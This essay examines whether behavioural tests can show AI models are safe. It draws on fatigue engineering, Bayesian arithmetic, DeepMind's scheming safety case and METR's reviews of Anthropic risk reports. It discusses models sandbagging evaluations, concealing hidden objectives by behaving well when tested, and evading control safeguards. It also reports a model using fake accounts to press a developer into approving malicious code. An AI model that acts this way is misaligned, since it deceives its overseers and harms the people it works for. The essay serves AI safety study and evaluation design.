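2. They succeeded because certain conditions held, and it is possible to say which.
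3. AI meets those conditions.

If all three are true, limits drawn from observed behaviour can make AI safe before anyone understands it.

Metal parts did become reliable before there was a theory of fatigue, although many people died in the meantime and tests of sound parts gave no protection against flawed ones. The history also shows what conditions this approach needs. The tests have to resemble service, and someone has to know the loads. The product has to stay the same long enough to build up a record. Failures have to be visible, and mild enough for people to learn from them. A part also must not behave better because it is being tested.

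Whether AI meets these conditions depends on the claim. A developer would need different evidence to show that a model gives a harmful reply in fewer than one in 100,000 billing conversations, that it can write a working cyberattack, that it cannot write one, and that it has no hidden objective.

### Failure rates and abilities

Behavioural tests work best for estimating how often a model fails in known uses. Seth and Sankarapu, who argue that regulators ask too much of such tests, accept that they can establish bounds on bias and robustness without evidence from inside the model. A developer can also check a forecast against real conversations after release. Even deployment simulation has sometimes been far off, so a developer who promises at most one failure in 100,000 replies should want a forecast well below that rate, and should keep counting failures after release.

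Tests can also show that a model has an ability. For example, a model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can do so, unless it copied the attack from its training data. A hidden objective would not weaken this evidence, because a model cannot fake success at a task whose result someone can check.

Most safety arguments depend on the reverse claim, that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A failed attempt is weaker evidence for this, because the tester may have used a poor prompt or the wrong tools, or the model may have failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for "narrow capability bounds" but not for "bounded catastrophic capability". The distinction is reasonable, because a test can show that a model failed at one task with one set of tools, whereas a claim about catastrophe covers everything that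 anyone might do with the model.

To put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, testers also need tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic deployed the model. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities from these tasks. Engineers likewise cannot set an upper bound on the fatigue life of a specimen that is still whole when the test ends.

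METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR also considered the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. The judgement seems sensible, but it is based on extrapolation and expert opinion rather than a measured limit.

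### When two models leave the same record

Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is about *absence claims*, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose that one model has no hidden objective and a second has the hidden objective of planting weaknesses in the software it writes. The second model acts on this objective only when it is confident that nobody will look, and it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Both models give good answers throughout the evaluation, so an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart, and running more tests would not help.

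Real tests are not quite this uninformative, since a concealing model may slip. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model conceals an objective, and that 99 per cent of honest models and 95 per cent of concealing ones pass the test. If the model passes, the chance that it is concealing something is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 4.8\%.$$

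Now suppose that auditors have a check on the model's internal activity that catches 95 per cent of concealing models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If the model passes this check instead, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 0.3\%.$$

| Chance of concealment beforehand | After passing the behavioural test | After passing the internal check |
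|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19.3% | 1.2% |

The behavioural test barely changes an optimist's or a pessimist's estimate of how likely a model is to be concealing unsafe behaviour. This matters because neither has a sound basis for their initial estimate. Engineers can count how many forgings contain a flaw, but nobody has a collection of released models in which the number concealing unsafe behaviour is known.

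A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Concealing models fail this test five times as often as honest models do, so a failure raises the chance of concealment from 5 to about 21 per cent. Behavioural tests can therefore help to uncover a hidden objective, though they do little to rule one out.

The figures for the internal check are optimistic. They come from the deception probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite, and they are percentages of answers, not of models. An honest model that answers 1,000 questions would set off such a probe about ten times, so an auditor would need to know how many alarms to expect from an honest model. A model might also have a hidden objective without being deceptive in any of the answers the auditor collects. And researchers measured the probes' accuracy in scenarios they had constructed. If the check caught only half of the concealing models in real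 audits, passing it would reduce the chance of concealment from 5 per cent after the behavioural test to 2.6 per cent. If it caught one in ten, the chance would fall only to 4.6 per cent.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both investigated after Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned exercise in the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model had used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, and both saw better behaviour from newer models. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Either explanation would produce the behaviour that both organisations saw.

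### Ways around the argument

Evaluators run many tests, and small differences can add up. If the tests were independent, passing 73 tests like the one in the example would reduce the chance of concealment about as much as passing the internal check. But a model that recognises one artificial scene will probably recognise the next. If the same models pass every time, the chance of concealment stays at 4.8 per cent after any number of tests. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to relying on several versions of a program. Varying the tests helps only if a model that recognises one test can fail to recognise another.

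Concealment also takes skill. A model has to notice that it may be watched, work out what an honest model would do, and keep this up without revealing the deception in its written reasoning. Evaluators can test for these skills without looking inside the model. The 5 per cent in the example is the chance that the model has something to hide multiplied by the chance that it is able to hide it. Suppose these are 10 per cent and 50 per cent. If tests bring the second chance down to 5 per cent, the product falls to 0.5 per cent, almost as low as after the internal check.

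A concealing model might sandbag these tests too, but doing so would already require some of the skills the evaluators are looking for. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for a model that is plainly bad at deception, but it becomes less convincing as models improve.

Defenders of behavioural testing also point to aviation, where regulators accept safety arguments based on tests. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the ways aircraft fail are comparatively well known, and that physics limits the conditions in which they operate. That is fair about aviation today, but engineers learned many of those ways from accidents, including those of the Comets and the F-111. Applying the same argument earlier would have ruled out much of the testing that made aircraft safe. The more important difference is that an aircraft does not change its behaviour because it is being tested, as an AI system might.

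A developer can also avoid the absence claim by making a *control* safety case, which assumes that the model may be misaligned and argues that the safeguards around it would still prevent serious harm. Damage tolerance similarly assumes that a structure may contain cracks. The developer's claim is then about how often the safeguards fail, which testers can measure by instructing a model to attack them.

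Seth and Sankarapu object that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, whereas laws often concern the model itself. A company that has to satisfy such a law cannot ignore this, but working safeguards are still worth having to prevent harm. A greater difficulty is that the test covers only attackers about as good as the one the testers used. If the released model is a better attacker, or holds back when told to attack, the safeguards may fail more often than they did in the test.

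### An audit with evidence from inside the model

Critics of interpretability say that it is too immature for regulators to use. Seth and Sankarapu agree that it cannot close the gap by itself, and for this reason they propose a voluntary trial and not a legal requirement. A developer would make a claim that verifiers can check on cases they have kept to themselves, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Along with its refusal rates, the developer would supply three pieces of internal evidence:

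- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour;
- an activation-patching result that identifies the components without which the model stops refusing;
- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training and not earlier.

An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the components would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The verifier would then reproduce each result inside secure hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret. The computing budget would be fixed in advance, for example at one day on an H100 chip, so that the verifier could not keep searching until it found something. The verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results.

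Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the largest models, doing the work on secure hardware is still too expensive, and companies may not want to give anyone access to the model from before safety training. The objection they take most seriously is that the audit might replace weak behavioural evidence with equally weak internal evidence, since a probe can pass every test without measuring what makes the model safe. They hope that three methods will be harder to fool than one. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

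The proposed trial would be a good start, but its example is not the hardest case. Testers can already observe whether a model refuses to help with weapons. It is harder to check that a model has no hidden objective, because a verifier would need examples of models that have one, and so far researchers have mostly had to build these themselves. A probe that detects planted objectives may still miss one that arises by accident in training.

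Seth and Sankarapu also say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, either evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone, or trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. The recent record does not favour the first outcome, since Anthropic's pre-release audit did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 and other Claude models later showed in the break-ins.

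They would also reconsider if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence about a company's processes as enough to show that catastrophic risk was absent. This is a poor test of their argument because oversight bodies can accept reasoning that turns out to be wrong. Britain's Air Registration Board accepted de Havilland's reasoning about the Comet, but the aircraft's cabins still broke.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

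Companies have begun to put such claims into safety cases. A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each and an argument for how they support the large claim. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons a step in the argument may not hold.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced, covering *scheming*, the covert pursuit of objectives that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used behavioural tests to argue that Gemini did not have both. DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini had no unintended objectives, which is harder to test than whether it lacks an ability.

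In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the argument using methods from other safety-critical industries. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument along with its tests, but doubted that the argument was strong enough to justify deploying a model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it only as research.

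For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, the comparison used in Bayes' rule. They rated the stealth tests as moderate evidence that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked it in deployment. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and a deployed model might have tools or accumulated information that the tested one lacked. The reviewers published no numbers because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective. The 95 and 99 per cent in the example above are also subjective, but the conclusion holds for any test that honest and concealing models pass about equally often.

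Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a faulty change got past ordinary controls into a system with great reach without anyone having to hide it.

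CrowdStrike is a good example. Knight Capital is a weaker one because it falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were also accidents, and a model that caused harm on purpose might have to hide its intentions for longer. But the cases show that DeepMind needed evidence for its assertion that ordinary oversight of staff prevents severe harm, and the reviewers found no case studies or formal analysis supporting it.

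They also object that no safety-critical industry accepts product tests alone, without evidence about how the organisation designs, builds and monitors the product. For metal fatigue, the FAA similarly ties its lowest scatter factor to control of production quality. A developer can supply such evidence without understanding how the model works internally. The evidence could show that someone would notice if the tests were poor or the deployed model differed from the tested one, but it would not show that the model is honest.

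### Why METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment running through a whole model is very unlikely to exist without anyone knowing. Anthropic bases this second claim on experience with earlier models, its knowledge of training, experiments in which it tried to train misaligned models, and its alignment tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe. Unless the models are too limited to do catastrophic harm, the safety argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that they don't have this kind of misalignment.

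Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

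METR thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion but gave little weight to the claim that the models had no hidden misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Evaluators should have better evidence in future. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. This should help METR judge whether the monitoring works and whether Anthropic has reported its tests fairly. It also partly answers Seth and Sankarapu's complaint that outsiders mostly see only behaviour. But if METR used the access only to read more transcripts, it still could not tell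 an honest model from one that conceals its aims well.

### What happens as models become more capable

An argument that a model cannot do serious harm holds only until models become capable of it. In its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

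It can also be hard to tell whether a model has passed a warning level, which makes the level much less useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that models will take over AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

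In the earlier example, a model had a 10 per cent chance of having an objective to hide, and tests had left a 5 per cent chance that it could hide one. If a later model is almost certainly able to hide one, the chance of successful concealment rises from 0.5 to nearly 10 per cent, even though the later model is no more likely to have such an objective. The evaluators might not notice the change, because the skills that help a model to hide an objective also help it to sandbag the tests for those skills. Anthropic's report lists related limitations. Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, they may change suddenly with scale, and its models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

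Developers are also adding these skills on purpose. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a model more useful, so a company whose safety case relies on their absence undermines that case by developing them. They recommend stating in a safety case which observations would invalidate it. An aircraft's safe life similarly sets in advance when the operator should retire a part.

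A developer could set a score on the stealth tests, well below the dangerous level, and stop arguing that a model is safe through inability once the model reaches that score. The developer would then need other evidence, such as safeguards that have held against attackers at least as capable as the new model, or checks of models' internal workings that have found hidden objectives without the auditors being told what to look for. Until it had that evidence, the developer could still use the model for work in which a hidden objective could do little damage.
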